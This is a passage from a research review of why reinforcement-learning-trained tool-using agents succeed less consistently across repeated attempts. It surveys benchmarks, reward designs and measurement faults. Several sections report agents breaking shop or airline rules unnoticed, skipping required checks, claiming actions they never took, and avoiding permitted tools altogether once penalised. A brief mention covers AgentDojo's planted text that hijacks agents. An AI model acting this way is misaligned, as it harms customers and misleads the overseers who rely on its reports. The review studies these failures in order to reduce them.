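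These artificial errors may differ from the ones agents make themselves, and Zhu and colleagues call them proxies. But a smaller test on BFCL used 191 real failed tool calls, about half from the trained version and half from the starting model. The trained version corrected 41.4% of them with its next action, and the starting model corrected 27.2%.

The same pattern appeared gradually during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while average step quality fell by 0.097. The researchers measured step quality throughout on the same 512 situations, taken from the starting model's attempts, so the agent reaching harder situations did not cause the fall.

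A lower step score doesn't always mean a worse decision, though. A programmer with ten submissions may sensibly use one on a rough draft to see which tests fail, and the draft's score doesn't include the value of that information. In FrozenLake, the step score is higher for faster routes, but the final reward is the same for slow and fast successes. Some of the decline may therefore reflect indifference to speed or a willingness to experiment, neither of which lowers p when there are enough turns.

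A likelihood analysis may help explain how a model can complete more tasks without taking better steps. On Terminal-Bench, the starting model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But over a whole successful attempt, the trained model assigned its own responses a far higher probability than the starting model did, with the logarithm of the ratio reaching about 228. Small changes in probability at every step can add up to a large change over a whole attempt, just as small error rates do.

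### When an action cannot be undone

A final 0/1 reward gives the same score to an attempt with no errors and an attempt with three repaired errors. If errors can be repaired, training can raise success by making the agent better at either avoiding them or repairing them. The reward favors avoiding errors only if repairs use up too many turns or sometimes fail.

In an invented example, an agent performs a task with 30 steps. Before training, it makes errors at 2% of steps and repairs 40% of those errors. After training, it makes errors at 3% of steps but repairs 80% of them.

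| | Errors can be repaired: p | pass^8 | Errors are final: p | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.008 |
| After training | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.001 |

Training makes this agent much more reliable where it can repair its errors, but less reliable where it can't. For example, the refund agent can't take the money back if it refunds a whole order by mistake. Programming tasks teach an agent to try something and fix it later, which is harmless in those tasks but can lose a shop money when the agent handles refunds the same way.

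This is a serious risk, but Zhu and colleagues infer it from the decline in step quality and don't test it with irreversible actions. Scoring only at the end also causes this problem only when the agent can undo mistakes in training that would be permanent in use. If a wrong refund is final in training too, the attempt fails the check on the final records, and the agent learns from the reward to avoid the error.

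Better recovery can also go with higher pass^k. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, trained an agent for everyday work such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, first on example attempts and then with GRPO. On the benchmark ClawEval, reinforcement learning raised average success from 36.2% to 45.1% and pass^3 slightly more, from 21.7% to 31.7%. Pass@3 rose by only 3.8 points. In a comparison of 100 attempts from before and after reinforcement learning, the trained agent recovered from failed commands and checked its own changes more often. Recovery was still the weakest of the abilities that Yu and colleagues examined, so the explanation may still be partly right, but training on the final score had improved it.

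### Scoring steps and varying the turn limit

If a single final score is the problem, scoring each step should help. Zhu and colleagues tried this on FrozenLake, where they could calculate the exact value of every move and use it as a process reward. They also tried GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that compares actions taken from the same situation in different rollouts, and PPO, which trains a second model to estimate how promising each situation is. To see whether agents had become better at avoiding errors, they allowed fewer turns in the test, which left less time for repairs.

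On FrozenLake with a quarter of the usual turns, Qwen3-4B solved 30.3% of tasks at least once in eight attempts before training and 28.7% after GRPO. It solved 38.4% after GiGPO and 38.5% after PPO, and exact step rewards also helped. GiGPO improved individual moves too. For Qwen3-8B, however, GiGPO reached 34.6% with a quarter of the turns, barely above the 34.0% before training. With all turns available, it did worse than GRPO.

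The benefit mostly disappeared on more realistic tasks. On BFCL, with a quarter of the turns, GiGPO and PPO raised Qwen3-4B's score by less than two points over GRPO. On DeepCoder-MT, GiGPO did no better than GRPO, probably because two rollouts seldom reach exactly the same program, which leaves few actions to compare. Zhu and colleagues also had a strong language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rate every action from 0 to 10, but the ratings weren't consistently useful as rewards across tasks. Better credit for steps can help, but only when the trainer can identify which steps are good. Per-turn rewards for customer-service agents have the same problem.

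Zhu and colleagues' method, BudgetMix, keeps the final score but changes the turn limit. For each group of rollouts, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the usual number of turns, and tells the agent how many turns remain. An attempt that runs out of turns gets a reward of 0. A low limit leaves little time to fix mistakes, so the agent has to get more steps right the first time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts, with BudgetMix applied to GRPO.

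| Test | A quarter of the turns: before | GRPO | BudgetMix | All turns: before | GRPO | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, ordinary GRPO brought no gain on any of the four tests, and BudgetMix beat it on all four. Across both model sizes and all three training methods, BudgetMix's average lead was 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns and a little over one point with all of them. Step quality stayed level or rose slightly during BudgetMix training but fell under ordinary GRPO. So scoring only the end of an episode doesn't by itself make individual steps worse, and much depends on how much room the training episodes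 leave for repairing mistakes.

These results use PASS@(k,T) with k fixed at eight, so they count tasks solved at least once in eight attempts. Fewer errors per step should also raise pass^8, the share of tasks solved on all eight attempts, but Zhu and colleagues don't report it.

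## Fourth explanation: broken rules seldom reach the reward

Some of an agent's actions are mistakes only because a written rule forbids them. For example, a refund tool will refund an order from 40 days ago even if the shop's limit is 30 days. According to this explanation, agents keep breaking these rules occasionally because an outcome reward penalises violations too rarely, or too vaguely, to train them away. Good evidence shows that outcome rewards leave agents breaking rules that don't affect the result. The evidence that this lowers measured pass^k is weaker, because in a benchmark like τ-bench any violation that turns a success into a failure also lowers the reward.

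### Penalised, hidden and rare violations

A broken rule can make the final result wrong. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench retail task in which the agent tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed from an order that no longer had the status "delivered", as the shop's rules require for an exchange. If such an exchange goes through, the final database differs from the expected one and the attempt scores 0.

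Other violations stay hidden because the final state is still correct. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who designed τ-bench, give the example of an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The customer did want the return, so the database ends up correct and the attempt scores 1. A hidden violation can't explain the measured gap between average success and pass^k, because both measures count the attempt as a success.

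Finally, a violation may cost the agent the reward whenever it happens, but happen so rarely that few training groups contain an example.

Violations seem to account for a minority of failures in most tests, though estimates vary widely. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), they made up 31% of a baseline agent's failures on τ²-bench. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-management software, includes 165 tasks with explicit checks for forbidden actions. In 2,640 attempts at these tasks, agents passed all the checks 91.2% of the time but completed the whole task only 66.8% of the time. About a quarter of the failures included a violation. Removing the violations would have raised average success by less than nine percentage points, even if every violating attempt had been otherwise flawless.

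*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) also puts the share at about 25% for the airline tasks in τ²-bench. However, if all the violations it detected were in failed attempts, as the paper states, its results for individual models imply that the share ranges from 25% of failures for GPT5-chat to 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro failed least often of the six models, so violations may account for a larger share of failures as an agent makes fewer other mistakes.

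### The arithmetic of a rare violation

Suppose the refund agent does everything right except that in 2% of attempts it forgets to check the refund deadline and pays out when it shouldn't. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains no such mistake is

0.98^8 = 0.85.

So 85% of groups provide no signal about the deadline, and the agent's pass^8 is also 0.85. The violation lowers average success by two percentage points and pass^8 by fifteen.

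A group that does contain the mistake provides a strong signal if the other seven rollouts succeed, because the failed one gets an advantage of −2.65. But if three others fail for unrelated reasons, all four failures get −1, and the advantage doesn't distinguish the missed deadline from a wrong order number. Over 25 passes through the tasks, as in the run by Zhao and colleagues, about four groups per task would include the mistake.

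Rare violations of different rules add up quickly. If an agent breaks each of ten independent rules in 2% of attempts, its average success is 82% and its pass^8 is only 20%. About 80% of eight-attempt groups contain at least one violation, but any particular rule is broken in only 15% of groups.

These figures are for a single task, but most rules apply to many. If a hundred training tasks have a refund deadline, about fifteen groups in each pass through the tasks will include a missed deadline, and the model can apply what it learns from one task to others. Rarity is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for rules that matter in only a few training tasks, such as an exception for one type of ticket.

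### What a zero leaves out

When an attempt scores 0, the model gets no information about which rule it broke, or whether it broke one at all. Training can single out a rule violation, like any other wrong step, only over many attempts.

Rules are also hard to learn because most forbid an action only under certain conditions. Exchanging the office chair would have been right if the order's status had been "delivered". A reward of zero makes the exchange less likely, but the model can respond either by checking the status first or by making fewer exchanges. To learn the rule itself, it also needs tasks in which the exchange is allowed and earns a reward.

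Scoring each turn can go wrong, though it ought to help. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents on the airline tasks in τ-bench and tested them on those in τ²-bench. Their first rewards gave 1 point for an action that exactly matched the expected one, 0.3 for a read-only step such as looking up a reservation, 0.1 for an unexpected change to the database, and small penalties for errors and repeated calls. They used a multi-turn version of GRPO that computes an advantage for each turn and adds the advantage of the final result.

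In failed attempts, the advantage from the final result was about −0.87, while a read-only step's own advantage was only about +0.05. Their sum was negative, so training discouraged the lookups that the reward was meant to encourage. An agent that looks up fewer reservations will miss more of the facts the rules depend on.

To fix this, Modecrua and colleagues first measured how strongly each type of step was associated with success. Read-only steps were equally common in successful and failed attempts, so they cut the reward for these steps to 0. They lowered the reward for unexpected database changes from 0.1 to −0.1. They also reduced the weight of the final result, especially for early turns, until no type of step received an advantage in the wrong direction. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, in percentages.

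| Training | Average success | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | not reported |
| GRPO, final score only | 54.0 | 30.0 |
| Multi-turn GRPO, final score only | 68.0 | 44.0 |
| First per-turn rewards | 54.0 | 28.0 |
| First per-turn rewards, less weight on the result | 56.5 | 32.0 |
| Calibrated per-turn rewards | 69.5 | 53.0 |

Calibrated rewards beat the best run trained with only a final score by 1.5 points on average success but by nine points on pass^4, as we would expect if better feedback on individual steps removed occasional mistakes. But nine points is only four or five of the 50 test tasks. A single test with four attempts at each of 50 tasks can only give a pass^4 that is a multiple of 2%, so the score of 53% may be an average over several tests. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, gained less, averaging 63.8% before training, 64.6% after training with only a final score and 66.7%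 with calibrated rewards.

Misdirected advantages also explain very little of the damage the first rewards did. Modecrua and colleagues attribute only 5%, or less than one point, of the 14-point difference between the run with those rewards and the best final-score run to advantages in the wrong direction. They attribute 70% to a lower learning rate and 25% to updates spread over turns that made no difference to the result. The calibrated rewards may well be better, but the lookup problem isn't the reason to think so.

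### When success already implies compliance

If the reward doesn't reflect rule violations, a separate check for them should add useful information. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, tested this with a program that compares every tool call with the written rules. The agent first learns to imitate those of its own attempts that succeeded and in which the program found no violations. Preference training then makes these attempts more likely relative to rejected ones. The method differs from GRPO, but the question of what a rule check adds to a success score applies to both.

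On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a program that checked for broken rules added almost nothing to the selection of successful attempts. In one set of attempts, only 1 of 152 successes broke a rule, which is unsurprising because a similar program blocked forbidden calls while the agent worked. In another set, without blocking, 10 of 189 successes (about 5%) broke a rule. A forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the ordinary success score had already excluded most violations.

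The result depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. When the larger model gemma-4-26B worked on the airline tasks without blocking, 17 of its 98 successful attempts broke a rule.

Preference training lowered the agent's success rate on the airline tasks from 40.0% to 31.7%. The agent made no changes to the database in 60 test conversations, so it broke none of the rules about changes. Yu explains that the rejected attempts mostly contained the kinds of change that the tasks required, so the agent learned to avoid making them. It still succeeded in some attempts because some tasks require no changes. The original Qwen3-8B succeeded in only 21.7% of attempts. It made about three changes per conversation and broke a rule with most of them.

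Successful attempts break rules more often in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text is planted in emails, web pages or other records to hijack the agent. An agent can pay a bill as the user asked and also send money to an attacker. The checking program flagged violations in 71 of 570 successful training attempts, but in 26 of these it had wrongly flagged the action the user requested.

Yu used preference training on Qwen3-8B with part of AgentDojo, varying which attempts served as rejected examples, and tested the model on other user tasks. The figures are percentages of attempts.

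| Training | Attempts with a violation | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 35.5 |
| Imitating compliant successes | 28.8 | 40.2 |
| Then rejecting failures without violations | 31.9 | 41.0 |
| Then rejecting any failures | 20.2 | 45.1 |
| Then rejecting attempts with violations | 10.3 | 39.9 |

When the model was trained to imitate all successes, including those with violations, 30.8% of its attempts contained a violation. Filtering out the successes with violations lowered that rate by only two points. The large gain came from showing the model its own violations as examples to avoid. Most of the useful information was therefore in attempts that an outcome reward would have scored 0, which supports the claim that a zero is too vague.

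Some of the improvement came from avoiding tools, though. In the banking tasks, legitimate payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. In the travel tasks that required the agent to change something, success fell from 64.3% to zero. The training data contained no accepted examples of the payment tool, so the model couldn't learn when a payment was allowed. Yu argues that a model must see an action in both permitted and forbidden situations to learn the rule instead of avoiding the tool. Even that wasn't enough in the travel tasks, where the trained agent stopped using the calendar tool despite 25 legitimate examples.

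Yu's tests don't include pass^k, and an agent that consistently refuses to act can follow every rule while failing the same tasks every time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) provides evidence that violations do affect repeated success. Blocking forbidden calls during τ²-bench airline conversations significantly raised success over two to four attempts and increased pass^5 from 51% to 67% of average success.

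### Rewards that penalise violations

A trainer can also lower the reward when the agent breaks a rule, instead of filtering attempts. *SENTINEL* (2026), a method for training agents on τ²-bench retail, subtracts 0.5 if the agent changes a record without first completing the required authentication. *ToolRLA* (2026) subtracts 10 for violations such as promising an investment return, so an otherwise perfect attempt with a violation scores about −7, below any attempt without one.

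If all eight attempts in a group succeed but one breaks a rule, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.5 or 10, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without a penalty, the group would provide no training signal.

The size matters a lot in a mixed group. Suppose four rollouts succeed and follow the rules, one succeeds but breaks a rule, and three fail but follow the rules.

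| Penalty | Clean success | Success with violation | Clean failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 0.5 | +0.94 | −0.13 | −1.21 |
| 10 | +0.51 | −2.62 | +0.20 |

A penalty of 0.5 barely discourages the violation. A penalty of 10 discourages it strongly but also makes the failures that broke no rules more likely, which could teach an agent that failing safely is good enough.

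*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) avoids this by normalizing penalties and outcome rewards separately before combining them. Breaking its rules didn't affect whether the agent succeeded. For example, the agent had to read a record before changing it and was not allowed to repeat a request that had just been refused. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke these rules in nearly every attempt. Adding a penalty for each forbidden action and credit for the corresponding correct one brought violations close to zero while success stayed high. This is the clearest evidence that an outcome reward can fail to reduce violations it doesn't measure.

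The method also needed a few scripted demonstrations of rule-following, because a model can't get credit for a correct action it never tries. Training with a penalty but no outcome reward reduced success to zero in every run, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. On a benchmark of real terminal commands, the full method cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt. But the agents solved only about a tenth of those tasks either way, so the result is weak evidence about agents that are already good.

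Scoring compliance rule by rule can also go with better results. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) based half of a GRPO reward on the weighted share of rules satisfied. On types of procedure the model hadn't been trained on, compliance rose by 17.5 points and the share of correct answers rose by 38 points. The tasks used artificial arithmetic tools, and another quarter of the reward measured how closely the agent's steps matched a reference solution, so the gains can't all be credited to the rule score.

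In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a working customer-support service. They trained Qwen3.6-27B with GRPO on 4,270 past conversations about a referral programme. The basic reward measured whether the company's records supported the agent's statements and whether those statements covered what human staff had said. They multiplied this reward by a factor that fell from 1 to 0.4 as a judging model found more rule violations, such as telling an invited customer about the inviter's bonus.

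The share of text answers with an unsupported statement or a rule violation fell from 26.7% to 17.2%. Giving more weight to factual precision reduced it to 12.3%. Replacing the general rule score with ten weighted checks, based on errors that human assessors had found, reduced it to 8.1%. The agent also answered more often, so withholding answers doesn't explain the drop.

In a live trial, the final version closed 80.8% of conversations without a human, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot. Assessors found a critical error in 0.7% of the agent's conversations they reviewed. The trial didn't include an agent trained without the rule penalty, so it shows that the system works but not how much the penalty contributed. The agent could only read records, not change them, so its violations were limited to what it said, and those are easier to correct than a wrong refund.

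### Successful attempts that skipped a check

Hidden violations may be common even in agents that score well. Rabinovich and colleagues looked for successful attempts in which the agent changed a reservation without first getting the information the airline's rules require. In one example, a customer asks to cancel a booking and says they made it this morning. The rules allow cancellation within 24 hours, but the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer is telling the truth, the result is still correct.

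They ran six models four times on each of 50 tasks. Among attempts that changed the database, between 8% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 17% (GPT5-chat) reached the right result after skipping a required check. Agents most often failed to check whether a flight was still available. The researchers had added a dedicated tool for this check, but they also accepted other ways of finding out, such as a flight search.

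The figures depend heavily on what one counts. *PolicyGuide* (2026) applied a similar test to each database change in successful attempts, not to each attempt as a whole. For a standard agent, 25.4% of the changes in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a required lookup.

These habits can also cause ordinary failures. Suppose an agent skips checking the booking date in one attempt in ten. It will still succeed every time with customers who give the right date, and training on those tasks will reward skipping the check as much as doing it. With a customer who gives the wrong date, it will cancel improperly in a tenth of attempts, which limits pass^8 to 43%. Training can correct the habit only if it includes enough customers who give the wrong date.

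*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how pass^k changes when hidden violations count as failures. GPT-5 judged τ-bench attempts by three models, including itself, on six requirements. Besides forbidden actions, these covered false statements about the rules, invented data, claims of actions the agent hadn't taken, and failures to follow the customer's wishes or answer questions. Between 27% and 78% of successful attempts broke at least one requirement.

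For GPT-5 on retail tasks, the stricter standard lowered average success from 79% to 58% and pass^4 from 58% to 24%. Pass@4 fell only from 92% to 87%, so on most tasks the model still had at least one fully compliant success in four attempts. Its hidden violations were therefore largely intermittent, and counting them widened the gap between average success and pass^4 from 21 points to 34. Mistral-Large-3's pass@4 on retail fell much further, from 84% to 36%, so on many tasks none of its four attempts was a compliant success.

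Random mistakes by the judge would also look like intermittent violations. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, so false alarms probably account for only a small part of the drop. But the six requirements are much broader than the written rules. Forbidden actions made up only 35% of GPT-5's errors in those flagged airline attempts, and most of the rest concerned what it told the customer.

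## The sceptical view: unfinished learning and faulty measurement

The four explanations all assume that something in outcome-rewarded training holds down every-attempt success. On the sceptical view, there is no such cause. Agents haven't finished learning, pass^k magnifies their remaining failures, and faulty tests cause some of those failures. This view accounts for a good part of the low pass^k scores on older benchmarks, but for less of the gap between average success and pass^k, because many test faults lower both numbers.

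### Reliability as a by-product of capability

An agent that succeeds on 95% of attempts at every task has a pass^8 of only 66%, however it was trained. Average success and pass^k also usually rise together and reach their maximum at the same point. A sceptic can therefore argue that a stronger model or a longer training run will close the gap between them without any change to the reward.

Rabanser and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which holds that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. A model that always succeeds is trivially consistent. They compare this with fairness, where a classifier that makes no mistakes can't make more of them about one group than another.

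They reply that the argument works only at perfect accuracy. Agents are far from that on realistic tasks and will probably remain so, because researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Until then, one agent may fail the same identifiable tasks every time, while another with the same average accuracy fails different tasks on each run. A company can keep only the first agent away from the tasks it will fail.

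The study's online results include a similar pair of agents. On 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 80.8% average success and an outcome consistency of 0.65, and another with 78.5% and 0.50. With five runs per task, average success minus pass^2 equals 5(1 − C)/16, where C is outcome consistency. Pass^2 was therefore about 70% for the first agent and 63% for the second. That seven-point gap is larger than the two-point gap in average success, but it amounts to only about two of the 26 tasks.

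Two agents with equal average scores can differ in consistency, which is a good reason to measure reliability separately. But this difference doesn't show that the reward causes low reliability, because it can also come from the agents' size, their data or the software around them.

Some evidence also suggests that stronger agents keep more of their average success over repeated attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 bugs from the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B tuned for this work, averaged 34.4% and had a pass^5 of 15.5%, less than half its average. Devstral-2, a larger model, averaged 63.5% and had a pass^5 of 49.1%, more than three-quarters of its average. But the two ran in different supporting software, and Devstral-2 averaged only 34.9% in the software used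 for DeepSWE-preview.

The sceptical argument is weak because it doesn't explain why the learning is unfinished. If training slows as the success rate nears 100% because groups of attempts without a failure give no signal, the sceptic and the critic of outcome rewards are describing the same problem. They disagree only if a different reward would get an agent to 100% sooner.

### Faulty tasks

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked every airline and retail task in the original τ-bench by hand and found that some answer keys broke the benchmark's own rules. In one retail task, the expected action was to exchange an item for an identical one, although the rules require a different option. In one airline task, the expected action was to issue a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the rules allow this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking.

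Many instructions were also too vague. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. They estimate that the faults limited scores to roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

Correcting the airline tasks raised average success from 45.3% to 78.9% for GPT-5, from 51.3% to 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 49.3% to 58.5% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, moving GPT-5 from last of the three to first. Zhao and colleagues trained their customer-service agents on these 165 tasks. Unless they corrected the answer keys first, they sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules.

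Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 airline tasks with known errors instead of correcting them. The table shows average results for 13 agents on the full set, taken from Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and on the remaining 26 tasks. The formula above gives pass^2.

| | All 50 tasks | 26 tasks without known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 44% | 62% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
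| pass^2 | 29% | 47% |
| Average success minus pass^2 | 15 points | 15 points |

Average success and pass^2 both rose by about 18 points, and the gap between them stayed the same. Rabanser and colleagues likewise report that accuracy improved for all the agents but consistency did not reliably improve. The agents' stated confidence matched their results better on the smaller set, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident.

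Removing faulty tasks can leave the gap unchanged because different faults have opposite effects on it. If a wrong answer key makes a task impossible for an agent that follows the rules, the agent fails every time and the task adds nothing to the gap. A vague instruction can widen the gap. If it doesn't specify which of two credit cards to use and the agent picks each with equal probability, the agent's success rate on the task is 50% and its pass^8 is 0.4%. Removing impossible tasks therefore widens the gap on the remaining tasks, while removing ambiguous ones narrows it.

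Faulty tasks explain a lot of the low scores on the original airline set but almost none of the gap, at least for two attempts.

### Customers who misstate the request

The language model that plays the customer sometimes gets its instructions wrong. Mishra and colleagues found that this tends to happen late in a conversation, when the model relies on recent messages and loses track of the original request.

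Barres and Dong found that the simulated customer made critical errors, which can make even a flawless agent fail, in 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) reports such errors in 4 of 194 conversations, or 2%, for the newer banking tasks. The table shows the best scores a flawless agent could get if these errors always caused failure and were equally likely on every task.

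| Tasks | Conversations with a critical customer error | Highest average success | Highest pass^4 | Highest pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 12% | 88% | 60% | 36% |
| Telecom | 6% | 94% | 78% | 61% |
| Banking | 2% | 98% | 92% | 85% |

No reward could train an agent past these limits. On retail, the customer's errors alone would put a flawless agent's pass^8 score 52 points below its average success rate. If the errors always fell on the same tasks, the limit on pass^8 would be higher, because the agent would fail those tasks every time but could pass all the others every time.

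This is the strongest part of the sceptical case, but it applies less to recent results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 91.2% on retail in the tests by Chen and colleagues, and the trained Qwen3.5-9B averaged 95.6% on telecom. Both scores are above the limits in the table, so customer errors in those tests must have been rarer, or some attempts must have succeeded despite them.

On the banking tasks, the simulated customer's errors are too rare to explain much of the gap between average success and pass^4. With one of the search tools, GPT-5.2 averaged 24.7% and had a pass^4 of 13.4%, a gap of 11.3 points. If critical errors occurred at random in 2% of conversations, removing them would narrow the gap by less than one point. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another recent benchmark with a simulated user, only 4 of the user's 312 replies were wrong. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested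 had large gaps without any simulated customer.

Errors by simulated customers can also raise scores. *ARGUS* (2026) describes customers who break their instructions in ways that help the agent reach the right final state. The rate of such false successes reached 64.7% with the worst combination of simulator and language model.

Real customers also make mistakes, probably more than simulated ones do. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent caused 48.9% of errors with simulated customers but only 24.5% with people, who caused most of the errors themselves. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same τ-bench tasks and found the simulators more uniform and cooperative. An agent's results may therefore vary more with real customers than benchmarks suggest, so simulation could also make the gap look too small.

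The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared simulated customers with people who had used the same GPT-5.2 agent on airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 61% of the time with people. With the benchmark's standard simulator, its success rate differed from that figure by 9 points when GPT 5.4 Mini played the customer, and by 21 points when either of two other models did.

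### Variation at temperature zero

Repeated attempts can differ even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next token. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that rounding is only part of the cause, because the same calculation on inputs of the same size can give identical results every time. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so the same request can get slightly different token probabilities in batches of different sizes.

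If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change decides which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

Their results also give a rough estimate of how much this matters. If tasks vary independently, the gap between average success and pass^2 equals the number of tasks times the variance of the single-run benchmark score. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of that score was between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points across six combinations of model and software. With 500 tasks, this implies an average gap of about 11 points, compared with about 8 points at the models' usual temperatures. Ten runs are too few to say that temperature zero is worse, but it clearly doesn't make agents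 consistent.

Lowering the temperature can also make an agent less capable. DeepSWE-preview's average success in its own software fell from 34.4% at temperature 1 to 19.2% at temperature 0.

Training still has some influence on this variation, though. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the numerical noise in token probabilities and found that it was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Training that makes the right action far more likely than the alternatives should therefore protect it from this noise. Where two wordings are equally good, the server's noise may determine which one the agent uses, but a reliable agent would finish the task with either.

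### Differences between training runs

Pass^k is computed from repeated attempts by a single trained model, so differences between training runs can't create the gap. But those differences can make one reward look better than another when both are equally good.

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured such differences for a 35B model that operates websites from screenshots. The model had a characteristic fault on each of several copies of real sites. On Fiverr, for example, it sometimes placed the correct order and then placed another. They trained it to take the right action instead, then measured how often it did so in new situations of the same kind. The result is a rate for one action, not average success or pass^k.

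For three of the faults, they trained the model on three separately collected datasets, using eight random seeds for each dataset. A seed fixes the random choices in training. Seeds explained at most 10% of the variance in results. For the hardest fault, a failure to click a filter on the job site Indeed, the choice of training data explained 48%. For the two easier faults, the largest share was variation between runs that neither data nor seed explained. Retesting the same trained model on fixed screenshots added almost no variance, but when Bjarnason and colleagues repeated whole tasks, an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

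In five training runs on the Indeed fault, the model clicked the filter in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test situations. An earlier draft of the paper reported 0 out of 14 and concluded that training couldn't fix this fault. Sahu and Pandey have now withdrawn that conclusion. They also withdrew a claim that results improved steadily with more training examples, because the pattern disappeared when they repeated the experiment with other data.

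They calculated that, with this much variance, a typical comparison of one run with a method and one without it would favour the wrong side between 33% and 44% of the time, even if the method really improved success by 7.7 points. This assumes the large spread they measured for faults that the model could fix only by clicking a precise spot on the screen. Results were much steadier for the Fiverr fault, where the model only had to learn to stop, averaging 97% across five runs with a standard deviation of six points. The estimate may also be too high for Chen and colleagues' customer-service experiments, which trained on hundreds of tasks, while Sahu and Pandey often used fewer than twenty examples.

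Even much less variance between training runs would matter. Modecrua and colleagues found that calibrated rewards for each turn raised pass^4 nine points above the best result from a final score alone. If pass^4 had a standard deviation of five points between training runs, the per-turn rewards would come out at least nine points ahead about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally good. Chance is a much less likely explanation for an effect that recurs across models and domains, such as the rise in mean pass^k in all twelve of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, even though those comparisons share starting models and test tasks.

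## Where the explanations predict different results, and what changed rewards show

The four explanations and the sceptical view predict different results when a trainer changes only one part of training. In the table, each view's predictions assume that it alone is correct. "Rises" means that pass^k rises more than the gain in average success would explain.

| View | Reward pass^k | Preserve entropy | Lengthen episodes | Penalise violations | Only train longer |
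|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for average success | Rises | No effect | No effect | No effect | Rises, but slowly |
| Training narrows behaviour too early | No effect | Rises | No effect | No effect | Stalls |
| Episodes are short and scored at the end | No effect | No effect | Rises on long tasks | Rises a little, if the penalty marks the wrong step | Stalls on late steps |
| Broken rules seldom reach the reward | No effect | No effect | No effect | Rises where a broken rule spoils the result | Rises very slowly for rare rules |
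| Learning is unfinished and tests are faulty | Reaches the same level sooner, at most | No effect | No effect | No effect | Keeps pace with the average until faulty tests stop it |

Several causes can act together, and few experiments change only one thing. Tests of entropy-preserving methods, varied turn limits (BudgetMix) and penalties for violations each gave some support to the explanation behind them, but most did not measure pass^k. Evidence on rewarding pass^k is the hardest to get, because the best-known alternatives to rewarding average success push training in the opposite direction, towards pass@k.

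### Training on pass@k

Training on pass@k moves weight from tasks the model nearly always solves to tasks it rarely solves. If the choice of objective matters for reliability, this should lower pass^k more than it lowers average success.

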